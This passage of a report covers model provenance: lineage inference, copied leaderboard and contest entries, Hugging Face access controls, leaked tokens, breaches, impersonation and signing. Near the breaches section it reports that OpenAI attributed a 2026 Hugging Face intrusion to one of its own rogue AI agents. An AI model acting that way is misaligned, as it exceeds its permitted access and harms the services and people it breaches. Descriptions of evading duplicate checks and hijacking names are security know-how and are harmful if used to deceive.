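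Distance can't show which model came first. For that, the researchers use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where w is a weight, μ is the layer's mean and E stands for an average. They add up k over the layers. The total tends to rise during a model's initial, general training and fall during fine-tuning, so the member of a close pair with the higher score is probably the parent. An algorithm then picks the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that run against the kurtosis scores. Suppose Heron and Heron-Law are 1 unit apart, Heron-Law and a further fine-tune of it are also 1 apart, and Heron and the further fine-tune are 1.4 apart. The cheapest tree is a chain through Heron-Law, and if Heron has the highest kurtosis, the chain starts there.

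Real hubs are messier, with exact copies, merges and dozens of quantized versions of the same model. A year later, Horwitz and colleagues replaced kurtosis with upload dates, after finding that the parent was uploaded before the child in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented parent-child pairs. They also assumed that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. They tested the new method on three model families from Hugging Face, and the table shows the percentage of models for which each method found the right parent.

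| Family | Always guess the most common parent | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

The older method did worse than guessing on the Llama family. The new one did much better but still got between one in seven and one in five parents wrong, which is accurate enough to map a hub but not to accuse anyone. The test also favored the new method somewhat. The right answers came from uploaders' own declarations, including any false ones, and where a merge's parents were documented, the method used them instead of inferring them. The test therefore doesn't show that the method could find the parents of an undeclared merge such as Quill.

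Upload dates are also unreliable in the cases that matter most to owners of private weights, because a stolen model posted before the original will look like the parent. Miqu appeared on the hub when Mistral's original was not there, so a tree based on upload dates would have put the leaked copy at or near the top. Dates don't help with the oldest models either, because Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face gives everything uploaded before March 2, 2022 that same date. Signed records of origin, covered in a later section, would be better evidence of which model came first.

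Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, offer a way to work out what went into a merge. Their tool samples weights from the same positions in every model and looks for the mixture that fits best. In the Heron example, it would solve

Quill − Heron ≈ a (Heron-Law − Heron) + b (Heron-Med − Heron)

for a and b, and should find about ½ for each. Subtracting Heron matters because the fine-tunes are nearly identical to it and to each other, which would make a fit to the raw weights unstable. For one real merge with a published recipe, the tool came within 0.011 of the true proportions.

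It can also check whether a model's weights match its declared parent. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible base models. It found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. But even if those comparisons were independent, the false positive rate could still be almost 3%, which is far too high for scanning a hub with 3 million models. A later section covers statistical tests for comparing a single pair of models.

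All these methods need weights that somebody has posted. As Casper and colleagues point out, nobody runs open-weight models centrally, so their spread and use are hard to track. The surveys miss internal uses such as Airbnb's, and the GitHub studies cover only public code that names the model it loads.

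## Copied entries on leaderboards and in competitions

People who submit a copied model to a leaderboard can benefit from hiding which model it came from. A copy that scores slightly higher than the original takes the original's place, and copiers can use the ranking to choose which model to start from.

Some leaderboards require public weights, so anyone can download the top model and submit a copy. The copier may not need to improve the model to outrank it. Test scores depend partly on chance, such as which questions the organiser draws, so small random changes to a model will sometimes raise its score. If someone submits five altered copies that are as good as the original, and chance alone decides the order, there is a five in six chance that one of the copies will finish first.

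### Three ways to run a ranking

Who can copy an entry, and who can check its origin, depends on how the organiser gets access to the models.

| Design | Who can copy the weights | Who can check their origin |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, scored by the organiser | Anyone | Anyone, by comparing files |
| Private submission of weights or code | The organiser | The organiser |
| Access through an API only | The developer and its hosting company | The developer; others can only study the answers |

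When weights are public, other entrants can do much of the checking for copied models, as they did on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Some contests also make a model's origin a condition of entry, as did the South Korean contest that led to the dispute over Upstage's Solar Open, which a later section covers.

In a private contest, rivals see only scores, but these can be enough to raise suspicion. In the thread *Are these wrong leaderboard submissions?*, about an AIcrowd contest to separate audio recordings into their parts, a participant noticed that several people's entries had exactly the same score as the organisers' baseline model. An organiser read the submitted code and confirmed that these entries were the baseline. For leaderboards that restricted training data, the organisers also planned to collect the winners' training code and reproduce their results. Reproducing results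 is a far better check of origin than an outsider can make from a score, but it takes a lot of computing.

Numerai, which pays for stock market predictions, makes copying less profitable. According to users in *What can explain so many models getting same score?*, people who submit the same predictions split a single share of the reward. A copier therefore still takes money from the original entrant, but can't collect more by submitting the same predictions many times.

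An organiser who can reach a model only through an API may not know which model they are testing. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and added the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face. Nobody had copied another developer's weights, but someone who had could have entered them in the same way.

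### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to test open models under identical conditions. The leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. In March 2025, burtenshaw, a staff member, announced the leaderboard's retirement.

Many duplicates were innocent. At one point the board had three entries for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, all with the same scores. In *Dedup redundant entries*, a user warned that equal scores don't prove two entries are the same model, because a merge of the 30-billion-weight LLaMA with an adapter also appeared to score the same as the plain model. Hugging Face responded by displaying a hash for each entry. Another user, in *Feature request*, proposed hashing the weights themselves instead of the files, and reusing the old scores when two models matched. Staff found the idea interesting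 but not a top priority. Duplicates still used a lot of computing time. When a developer resubmitted a large model just to correct its name, staff replied in *Model is repeated* that the second run wasted about a full day of computing.

The clearest case of deliberate copying involved Upstage's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 fine-tune. Users noticed that a model from a company called DeepNight had exactly the same results, although the two model cards listed different training data. DeepNight's card had originally been almost identical to Upstage's. In *Someone possibly just reuploaded this model and renamed it*, a user says that DeepNight changed the card after being asked about it and later removed the model's discussion page.

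A staff member compared the files and found that they did not match. Upstage's model had 15 files of 10 gigabytes each, and DeepNight's had 30. The copier had probably saved the same weights at four bytes each instead of two, which increases the size of 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 280. Saving weights in a longer format changes every file hash without changing the model. Staff flagged the entry as extremely likely to be a copy because both models generated the same text with the same probabilities, and DeepNight's model disappeared from the hub.

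In *[FLAG] deepnight-research/llama-2-70B-inst*, a former DeepNight intern confessed to copying the model to impress people and apologised to Upstage. The intern said someone else had entered it on the leaderboard without knowing it was a copy. An organiser who punishes whoever submits a copied model may therefore punish the wrong person.

Merges caused more trouble than plain copies, because they could reach the top without any training and usually broke no licence. jeonsworld, in *CarbonVillain en 10.7B v4*, describes a merge made without training that ranked first on December 30, 2023. According to *CarbonVillain*, its model card, its parents were two earlier CarbonVillain models. Another user then merged version 4 with version 2. If both merges used equal shares, the result was roughly

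½ (½ v1 + ½ v2) + ½ v2 = ¼ v1 + ¾ v2,

so a new entry on the board was little more than a different mixture of the same two models.

Hugging Face decided to hide merges from the leaderboard's default view, relying on a "merge" tag in the model card. Some users removed the tag. *Announcement*, a post by clefourrier for the leaderboard team, introduced automatic flags for untagged models that the team's software identified as merges. Owners could clear the flag by adding the tag, and the board reread the model cards every hour. One user posted a list of about 40 other suspected merges, many near the top, based mostly on the owners' own descriptions. When the owner of one of these models protested that the flag was false, clefourrier pointed out that the model card contained the recipe for merging two models.

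People also disagreed about what counted as a merge. Hugging Face said a fine-tuned merge still counted, and a user agreed that otherwise anyone could remove the label with a little training. The team was less sure about "mixture of experts" models, which keep several networks side by side and use only some of them for each word. Another user asked about models that have only one parent but repeat some of its layers. A rule about merges could not settle whether a model's maker had given enough credit.

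The label also affected people who had hidden nothing. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that hiding merges alongside flagged and deleted models made the merges look disreputable. Staff replied that the lineage of merges was almost impossible to trace, because people were merging merges of models that no longer existed. Nobody could tell, therefore, whether an ancestor had been trained on the test questions. Staff had also seen models that went through several rounds of merging and fine-tuning score well without being as useful as their scores suggested. Missing credit was therefore a problem for the leaderboard's accuracy as well as for the original developers.

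Flagging models for other misconduct, such as training on the test questions, remained a manual process. Staff explained in *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data* that an automatic process could let people flag a competitor's model for the wrong reasons. The manual process protected entrants from false claims, but left a small team to read the complaints.

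In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* notes that some top models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of merging or fine-tuning. The new version gave priority to a hand-picked list of developers and to models that users voted for. This pushed obscure re-uploads down the queue, but didn't solve the labelling problem. CoolSpring found in *Incorrect hide filters on some models* that the board had marked two correctly labelled merges as deleted or incomplete. In late 2024 a user complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that merges still appeared as ordinary models, and staff offered to flag any that people reported.

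### Contests that pay for the best public model

Copying is more tempting when first place pays. Bittensor is a network of contests, called subnets, that pay in a cryptocurrency. Entrants are known as miners, and validators score their work. (Its documentation also uses "weight copying" for something unrelated to model files. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* is about validators who copy each other's scores instead of testing the miners.)

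Subnet 9, run by the company Macrocosmos, paid miners for language models. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9* says that miners uploaded their models to Hugging Face and only the top model in each competition earned anything. The subnet's documentation for validators, *Validator*, says the rules have to undermine the "obvious optimal strategy" of copying other miners' public models. Subnet 97, called Distil, also pays only the winner. Its miners compress a large model into a smaller one and must keep the smaller model's weights public.

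Both subnets make miners commit to a model before validators score it. The miner records a hash of the weights, or the exact version of a repository, on a blockchain, a public ledger that grows in numbered blocks. Validators can then check that the miner has not swapped the model, and the block number shows who committed first. On Distil, a miner can commit only one model per account key and can never change it. A disqualified miner can still register another key, so the rule only makes repeated attempts more expensive.

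The order of events matters. If a miner makes the weights public before committing to them, a quick rival could download the files and commit first. Delayed disclosure closes this gap. Suppose a miner records a hash on Monday, keeping the files secret, and publishes them on Wednesday. A rival who copies them on Wednesday gets a later block number, and the hash reveals nothing useful in the meantime. *Affine*, a September 2025 guide to the subnet of that name, describes delayed commitments of this kind, and a rule that keeps the earliest when two miners enter the same model. (A later section covers timestamps as evidence outside competitions.)

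The next step is to remove duplicates. The March 2026 version of unarbos' *Distil*, the subnet's official documentation, says that validators hash each model's weight files and disqualify any later entry with the same hash. This stops someone from resubmitting the winner under a new name. But changing one weight from 0.5000 to 0.5001 gives the copy a completely different hash while the model behaves almost exactly as before, so the earlier commitment proves only that the first miner had a different file.

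Distil therefore also compares how the models behave. In March, validators recorded how far each model's predictions were from the large model's at each position in two test passages. They treated two models as copies if the cosine similarity between their lists of results was above 0.9999. Cosine similarity measures how closely the patterns in two lists of numbers match, and equals 1 when the patterns are identical. The June version of unarbos' *Distil* sets a stricter threshold of 0.99999 and also compares the models' internal activations.

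It is possible to work out how much noise would defeat this check. If random noise adds a change of relative size r, unrelated to the original pattern, the similarity becomes

1 / √(1 + r²) ≈ 1 − r²/2.

This falls to 0.99999 when r is about 0.0045. A copier who changes the measured values by half a percent would escape, whereas a threshold of 0.9999 would catch changes of up to 1.4%. The higher threshold probably protects honest miners from being flagged, since their models all imitate the same large model and may resemble each other.

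### Winning by a margin

Because noise can defeat duplicate checks, these contests also require a later entry to be clearly better. On subnet 9, validators reduced the earlier model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by a percentage before comparing it with a later one. With a margin of 0.5%, an earlier loss of 2.000 counts as

2.000 × (1 − 0.005) = 1.990.

If the earlier model has a loss of 2.000, a later model wins only with a loss below 1.990. An exact copy at 2.000, a noisy copy at 2.001 and an honest improvement to 1.995 all lose. Validators made this comparison separately on each batch of text and counted the wins, so a slightly better model could win on some batches and lose on others. The margin also depended on the age of the earlier model.

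Distil has raised the margin by which a challenger must beat the current winner. In March 2026 the margin was 1%, on a score where lower is better. Distil's *How It Works* gives the example of a winner at 0.0972. A challenger has to score below about 0.096 (0.0972 × 0.99), so 0.0965 loses even though it is better than the winner's score. The subnet later switched to a combined score where higher is better, and on May 10 it raised the margin from 3% to 5%. If the winner has 0.600, a challenger now needs more than 0.630.

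The margin was raised to make lucky wins less likely. According to unarbos, random variation alone had been replacing the winner in about 27% of rounds, and the higher margin, together with longer tests and changes to the scoring, reduced this to under 6%. Even at 6%, a copier who kept entering could still win by chance. If each round were independent, the chance of at least one lucky win in ten rounds would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The copier would also have to pay a registration fee for each new key and get past the duplicate checks.

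A margin can also send the reward to the wrong person. Suppose the current winner on Distil has a score of 0.600 and Ana submits an improved model that scores 0.615. She earns nothing because she hasn't beaten the winner by 5%. Ben then downloads her public weights, improves them to 0.632 and takes the whole prize, although nearly half of the gain was hers. Distil compares challengers only with the current winner, so Ben doesn't have to beat Ana by 5%. Subnet 9 compared every pair of models, which would have given Ana more protection. With a smaller margin, Ana would have been paid, but more copies would also have passed by luck.

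The rules allow miners to build on each other's work. The subnet 9 documentation says that miners "can and should copy other miners" if they then improve the model. Affine describes its contest as copy-proof, but also expects miners to download the best model and improve it. A miner's guide, *Affine SN120 mining harness*, describes training an adapter on the reigning winner, which changes 160 of the model's 1,026 blocks of weights and leaves the other 866 identical. The software then confirms that the result differs from the winner, so that validators do not reject it as a copy. Another candidate, *sn120-ring-r34-3085*, combines 85% of the winner's changes to a shared base model with 30% of another model's changes to that base. All 1,045 of its blocks differ from the base, so hashing each block would reveal little about the models it came from. These methods are legitimate in a contest that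 invites them, but the winner's payment does not reach the people whose weights the winning model contains.

Paying only the winner also discourages sharing. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* says that this "encouraged model hoarding" on subnet 9. The company replaced the contest with a system in which miners train a model together, so they no longer compete by submitting finished models that others can copy.

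Nobody has published a rate of copied entries for any of these leaderboards or contests. The Affine miner's guide reports that validators had accepted only four of 271 submissions by August 8, 2026, but most of the others could have failed because they weren't good enough. At that time, a challenger had to win by more than 0.02 and by more than three standard errors (a measure of chance variation in the result). Counting identical hashes would give only a minimum number of copies, and it would be hard to agree on what counts as a copy in a contest where most serious entries may start from the previous winner.

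## Access controls on model hubs, judged by audits and breaches

Hugging Face's controls can keep a checkpoint private only while outsiders lack a working credential for it, such as a password or an access token. A token is a secret string that a program uses instead of a password. Security companies and academic researchers have found thousands of tokens and other keys in public code. Their audits and two break-ins at Hugging Face show where the controls fail.

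### What each control stops

Making a repository private keeps outsiders away but leaves it open to colleagues. On Hugging Face, a company or research group keeps its models in a shared account called an organisation. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes four roles for members. A reader can download everything the organisation owns. A contributor can also create repositories and change the ones they create, a writer can change or delete any repository, and an admin can also manage members. In a laboratory of 30 people, a thief who takes over any member's account can download every private model.

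Organisations on paid plans can narrow this with resource groups. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, only a group's members can see a private repository assigned to it. If four of the 30 people work on an unreleased model, putting it in its own group means the organisation has to protect only their accounts and those of its admins, who manage all groups.

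Gating is meant for sharing a model with selected outsiders, for example before a wider release. To choose them individually, the owner must switch from automatic to manual approval. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the owner approves individuals, not their employers, and can withdraw approval at any time. The owner can see each applicant's name, email address and request date. Members of the owner's organisation do not have to request access unless the owner chooses to require it, and admins and the repository's creator are exempt even then.

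A gated model's access list may not show who uses the model. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* suggests that one employee request access to a gated model and then create a token for the employer's production system. The model's owner would see one name, however many people used that system.

Tokens come in three kinds. A read token can download every repository its owner can, including private ones that belong to the owner's organisations. A write token can also change any repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions its owner selects. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for production. It also recommends a separate token for each machine or program, so the owner can cancel one without interrupting the rest.

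By default, an organisation accepts all three kinds of token from its members. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* says organisations on paid plans can refuse the two broad kinds, or require an admin to approve each fine-grained token. Admins on the enterprise plan can also revoke a member's token, though the token keeps working outside that organisation. Anyone who finds a leaked token can disable it everywhere by sending it to a public address on the hub, without showing any connection to the owner.

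Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and stops someone who has only the password. Paid organisations can require it of all members, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. Two-factor login does not protect tokens, because programs use them with nobody present to type a code.

Secret scanning and audit logs reveal problems without blocking anyone. Hugging Face scans every upload for keys that developers have left in their code. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the company emails the developer only if the scanner confirms that the key works. This check can fail for technical reasons such as a network error, and users can turn the emails off. The scan covers only uploads to Hugging Face, so finding a key in code on GitHub requires a different scanner.

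Audit logs, another paid feature, record who changed members' roles, a repository's visibility or its stored secrets, and when they did so. The full list of events in Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* does not include file downloads, so an admin could see that someone had made a private model public but not that someone had copied it with a stolen token. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers download totals for each repository, which might show an unusual jump but not who downloaded the files.

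### One checkpoint from upload to deployment

Suppose a company called Tern has trained a speech recognition model and wants to run it for customers without releasing the weights. Each step toward deployment involves a credential that could expose them.

1. An engineer logs in to Hugging Face from the training machine. Hugging Face's login command saves a token there and renews it automatically as long as the engineer keeps using it. Anyone who can read the engineer's files can copy the token.
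2. Tern sets up a build service, such as GitHub Actions, to upload each new version. The older method is to store a token with that service, where it stays valid until someone revokes it. Hugging Face announced an alternative in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026): the service proves its identity and gets a temporary token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, this token works for one repository and expires after an hour. An hour is plenty of time to copy a checkpoint over a fast connection, but the thief could not reach Tern's other models.
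3. The hub's storage system issues another token for moving the files. Hugging Face gives it no more access than the token used to request it, so a narrow token at the previous step keeps this one narrow too.
4. The checkpoint is now in Tern's organisation, and every colleague who can read it has an account that a thief could take over.
5. A colleague pastes a read token into a notebook to test the model, then publishes the notebook on GitHub. The token exposes this checkpoint and every other private model that the colleague can read.
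6. The server that answers customers downloads the weights when it starts, and needs a token to do so. Hugging Face tells users of the ready-made software images it offers with Dell to supply a token at that moment. If Tern writes the token into the image instead, everyone who obtains the image gets the token as well.

Tern can reduce the risk at the last two steps by using fine-grained tokens that can read only this repository. A leaked token would still expose the checkpoint. After deployment, the server also holds a complete copy that the hub's permissions don't protect, so Tern has to rely on its own security there.

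### What audits of leaked tokens found

In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face API tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Lasso tried each token it found on Hugging Face's identity check, and 1,681 worked. Together they gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 (39%) had write access, 77 of them to organisations' repositories. Lasso demonstrated the write access by creating an empty repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation.

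Write access is dangerous mainly because someone could replace a popular model with a harmful one. Stealing weights requires only read access, and the tokens Lasso found gave access to more than 10,000 private models. Lasso also found an older type of token, issued to organisations instead of people, which Hugging Face had announced it was retiring. These tokens no longer gave write access, but Lanyado reports that they still allowed downloads of private models, including one of Microsoft's, until Hugging Face fixed the fault. Many of the organisations that Lasso warned revoked their tokens the same day.

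Two years later, the security company Wiz checked Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading private AI companies, except a few with no presence on GitHub. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of those it checked, or roughly 30 companies, had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify. Wiz searched old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts, as well as the companies' main repositories. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public repositories of its own and only 14 members on GitHub.

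The 65% figure covers secrets for any online service, so it is not the share of companies whose weights were at risk. In one case Wiz describes, a single Hugging Face token left in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply. Hugging Face's public revocation address helps in such cases, since whoever finds a token can disable it without waiting for the company to reply.

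Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public AI apps, which are small web programs that let people try a model in a browser. The apps were on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 3,418 different secrets in 4,846 of the apps, or about 0.5%. Only 125 of the secrets were Hugging Face keys. One Hugging Face key belonged to the Replicate team's official account. The team had left it in the software image of one of its apps, and the images of 76 other apps also contained it.

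The drop from Lasso's 1,681 tokens to Gu and colleagues' 125 does not show that leaks have become rarer, because the two studies counted differently. Lasso searched all kinds of code on both GitHub and Hugging Face, and counted only tokens that still worked. Gu and colleagues searched only apps, and relied on a scanning tool to recognise the secrets.

Gu and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face's scanner misses many secrets, because 2,934 were in the source code of apps on the site. They are probably right, but the scanner may have reported some of them to developers who then did nothing.

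Lasso and Wiz sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but both confirmed that the secrets they counted were real. Neither reports that a thief used one to steal a model. Model owners might not know if this had happened, because the audit logs leave out downloads.

### Breaches of the hub itself

A breach of the hub can also expose the credentials of owners who keep them out of their code. Apps on Hugging Face, called Spaces, often need keys for other services, and developers are supposed to store these as protected secrets instead of in the code. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (May 31, 2024), Hugging Face said it had detected unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets. It did not say how many, or whether anyone had used them to download private models.

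Hugging Face revoked some tokens, emailed the affected users, abolished organisation tokens and made fine-grained tokens the default. It also said it would retire the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", but its documentation still lists both as options. Gu and colleagues counted 253,755 stored secrets in 132,853 Hugging Face apps, using data up to December 2025.

In July 2026, Hugging Face reported an intrusion that reached some internal datasets and service credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no tampering with public models and advised users to replace their tokens. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to one of its own AI agents.

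### Why a repository name proves little

Someone without access to an owner's account can pass off files as the owner's by choosing a similar name or taking over one the owner has given up. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name, as in "openai/privacy-filter", and many programs download whatever files are under that name.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. If the account's models vanish with it, programs that load them stop working and developers notice. The change is harder to spot if the owner first transferred a model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name and uploads a model under the old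 title, the redirection ends and programs silently download the stranger's model.

In a test, Unit 42 registered abandoned names and uploaded its own models under them. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models, deployed the substitutes. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that others could reuse. Google now scans for such models daily and blocks them from deployment.

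Name reuse could also misdirect credit. A derivative's model card lists its parent by account and model name, so someone who registers a deleted account's name might appear to be the source of models they had nothing to do with.

Unit 42 advises developers to request a particular commit, a saved version of a repository with its own identifying code. A stranger's repository would not contain that commit, so the program would load nothing from it. This protects a developer who began with the right model from a later substitution, but it cannot show that the first download was genuine. The author's name on a commit doesn't prove that the model is genuine either. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* warns that anyone who can upload to a repository can enter another person's name and email address as the author, although signed commits offer a stronger check.

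OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In May, an impostor uploaded an imitation under the account name "Open-OSS", without needing to take over an abandoned name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The imitation also came with instructions to run a program that, on Windows, installed password-stealing software.

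The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake but only indirect evidence about the downloads, and the number of real victims is unknown. A high download count, like a familiar name, is therefore weak evidence that a model is genuine.

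Impersonation can also lead to stolen credentials. The software collected login cookies from victims' browsers, and HiddenLayer warns that a thief can use these to get into an account without the password or second factor.

### After an approved user has the files

Hub permissions protect weights only until the owner shares them. If the owner withdraws a user's approval, that user cannot download the model again but keeps the files they already downloaded, so cancelling every approval after the LLaMA leak would not have affected the torrent.

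Owners who want outsiders to try an unreleased model can avoid this problem by running it on their own server and letting outsiders send it queries, so that nobody else receives the weights.

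## Signing, encrypting or altering a model before release

Hub permissions can't protect a model once its owner hands over a copy, so any further protection has to come with the files or be built into the machine that runs them. An owner can sign the files so that users can check whose they are, encrypt them so that only approved people or machines can read them, or alter the weights so that the model runs normally but is hard to fine-tune or merge. Signing is easy and reliable but doesn't prevent copying. Encryption does, as long as the person running the model can't get the key. Researchers have undone most of these alterations to weights, in one case for less than a dollar.

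### How model signing works

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the industry group Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in June 2025. Suppose Tern, the speech recognition company from the earlier example, signs its model with OMS before releasing it.

1. Tern's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file.
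2. The software writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. For a release with 20 files, the manifest takes up a few kilobytes, even if the weights take up 56 gigabytes.
3. Tern signs the manifest. It can use its own private key, which it keeps secret while anyone can check the result with the matching public key. It can also use Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to a login, such as an email account, so that Tern has no permanent key to lose.
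4. If Tern uses Sigstore, the service records the signing in a public log that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. The manifest and signature go into a separate file beside the model, so signing leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. A user downloads everything and recomputes the hashes. The user's software compares them with the manifest, checks the signature against the identity the user expects, and confirms that the signing appears in the log.

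The user has to know whose signature to expect. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for checking a model requires the claimed identity and the login provider behind it. The impostor who uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter as "Open-OSS" could have added a valid signature under that name. A signature from OpenAI on the real model would have exposed the fake only to users who required OpenAI's signature.

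PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity, because one they don't recognise may mean that someone else is signing as them.

Nvidia signs every model in the NGC Catalog, its own model hub. OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so authors can keep using the tools they know. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, describes levels of maturity for adopting signing and uses Nvidia as its example. Signing is therefore in real use, but mostly by Nvidia, a large company that controls both the models and the hub.

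Automatic signing at upload would spread faster than a tool that authors have to run themselves. But if an intruder changes the weights between training and upload, the hub will sign the changed version. Tern can avoid this by signing the weights as soon as training ends.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but it doesn't show who trained the model. Someone who wants to pass off Tern's model as their own can delete the signature file, sign the same weights under another name and upload them, and every check will succeed. Like any hash comparison, the original signature also can't show that an altered copy came from Tern's model.

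Developers are working on signed records with more detail about a model's origin. In a discussion on GitHub, ralphbean distinguishes a signature, which covers the integrity of the files, from a provenance attestation and an AI bill of materials. A provenance attestation describes how the model was built. An AI bill of materials lists what went into it, such as training datasets, base models and software. For Heron-Law, the law firm's model in the earlier example, the bill of materials would list Heron, the legal documents used for fine-tuning and the training program. ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should include hashes of these other documents, which would tie them to a particular release.

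A bill of materials could fix some of the broken links that surveys of hubs have found, because it can identify the parent model by hash instead of by name. The hash stays the same even if the owner renames the account or deletes the model, or if someone else takes over the name. Signing the model card along with the weights would also tie the declared lineage to an identifiable signer and make later edits visible.

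None of this ensures that the declaration is true. The hobbyist who merged two models into Quill could leave Heron out of a signed bill of materials as easily as out of a form on the hub. A company with customers and lawyers would probably hesitate to sign a false list, but an anonymous uploader has little to lose by signing one.

### Proving who had the model first

An owner can prepare for a dispute by recording a hash before release. Tern computes a hash of its manifest and has an independent party record it with the date. A timestamping service, for example, signs the hash together with the time. Tern can keep the model secret until release. If someone later claims the model, Tern produces the files, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Tern had them by that date.

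Sigstore's log can serve the same purpose, since nobody can backdate an entry. However, an entry publicly links the signing to Tern's identity, which Tern may not want before a launch.

The date of a recorded hash could matter in a case like Miqu, where upload dates suggested the wrong owner. If Mistral had recorded a hash when it finished the main training in September 2023, it could have proved that it had the model four months before the leak. Mistral didn't need this proof because people believed its chief executive, but a student with an unknown model might need it.

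An altered copy won't match the recorded hash, so in a dispute Tern also needs a test showing that the suspect model is related to the dated files. Later sections cover such tests. Tern must keep the dated files unchanged.

A dated record proves that someone had the weights by that date, but not that they created them. A thief who takes the weights before Tern has recorded anything can record them first. Tern can guard against this by recording hashes of early checkpoints, training data lists and logs throughout training. Someone who stole only the finished model could not produce files to match months of earlier entries. These records are also the easiest defence against a false accusation of copying, since an accused developer can use them to show how the model developed.

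### Encrypted files and protected hardware

An encrypted checkpoint is useless to anyone without the key, including an intruder on the hub or a thief with a stolen access token. But Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taylor Unswift* that a model cannot run on weights encrypted in the ordinary way. The person running it has to decrypt them first and then has a plain copy. Anyone who encrypts a file therefore has to trust everyone with the key. Encryption would have protected Miqu on the way to Mistral's customer, but not from the customer's employee if that employee could reach the decrypted files.

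Encryption slows a model only at startup. A modern processor can decrypt a gigabyte or more per second, so a 56-gigabyte model takes about a minute at most to decrypt.

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer run a model without being able to read it. It relies on processors that seal off part of their memory, even from the machine's administrator. Nvidia has built this into its data centre GPUs since the H100. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server. When the customer's machine starts, its chips produce a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and the software running on it. The key server compares the report with a list of approved set-ups and, if it matches, sends the key into the sealed memory, where the model is decrypted and answers the customer's queries.

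The owner also keeps some control after delivery, because a machine must request the key again each time it restarts. The owner can cut off a customer by refusing that request.

Confidential computing protects the weights from a dishonest customer only if the chip maker has made no serious mistakes, the approved software cannot leak the weights, and the customer cannot physically tamper with the chips. Physical tampering is the hardest of these risks to rule out when the customer owns the machine and has months to work on it. Confidential computing is therefore better suited to a rented server in a third company's data centre than to a computer in the customer's office.

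Encryption slows the model down mainly when data moves into and out of the GPU, since calculations inside it run at normal speed. For a large language model the delay should usually be small, because questions and answers are short and most of the time is spent on calculation. But encryption also slows down loading the weights, and any set-up that keeps moving them between the GPU and the computer's main memory.

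*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists protected hardware and confidential inference among the technical controls against model extraction and distillation. Protected hardware can keep the weights from being read, but it cannot stop a customer from distilling the model.

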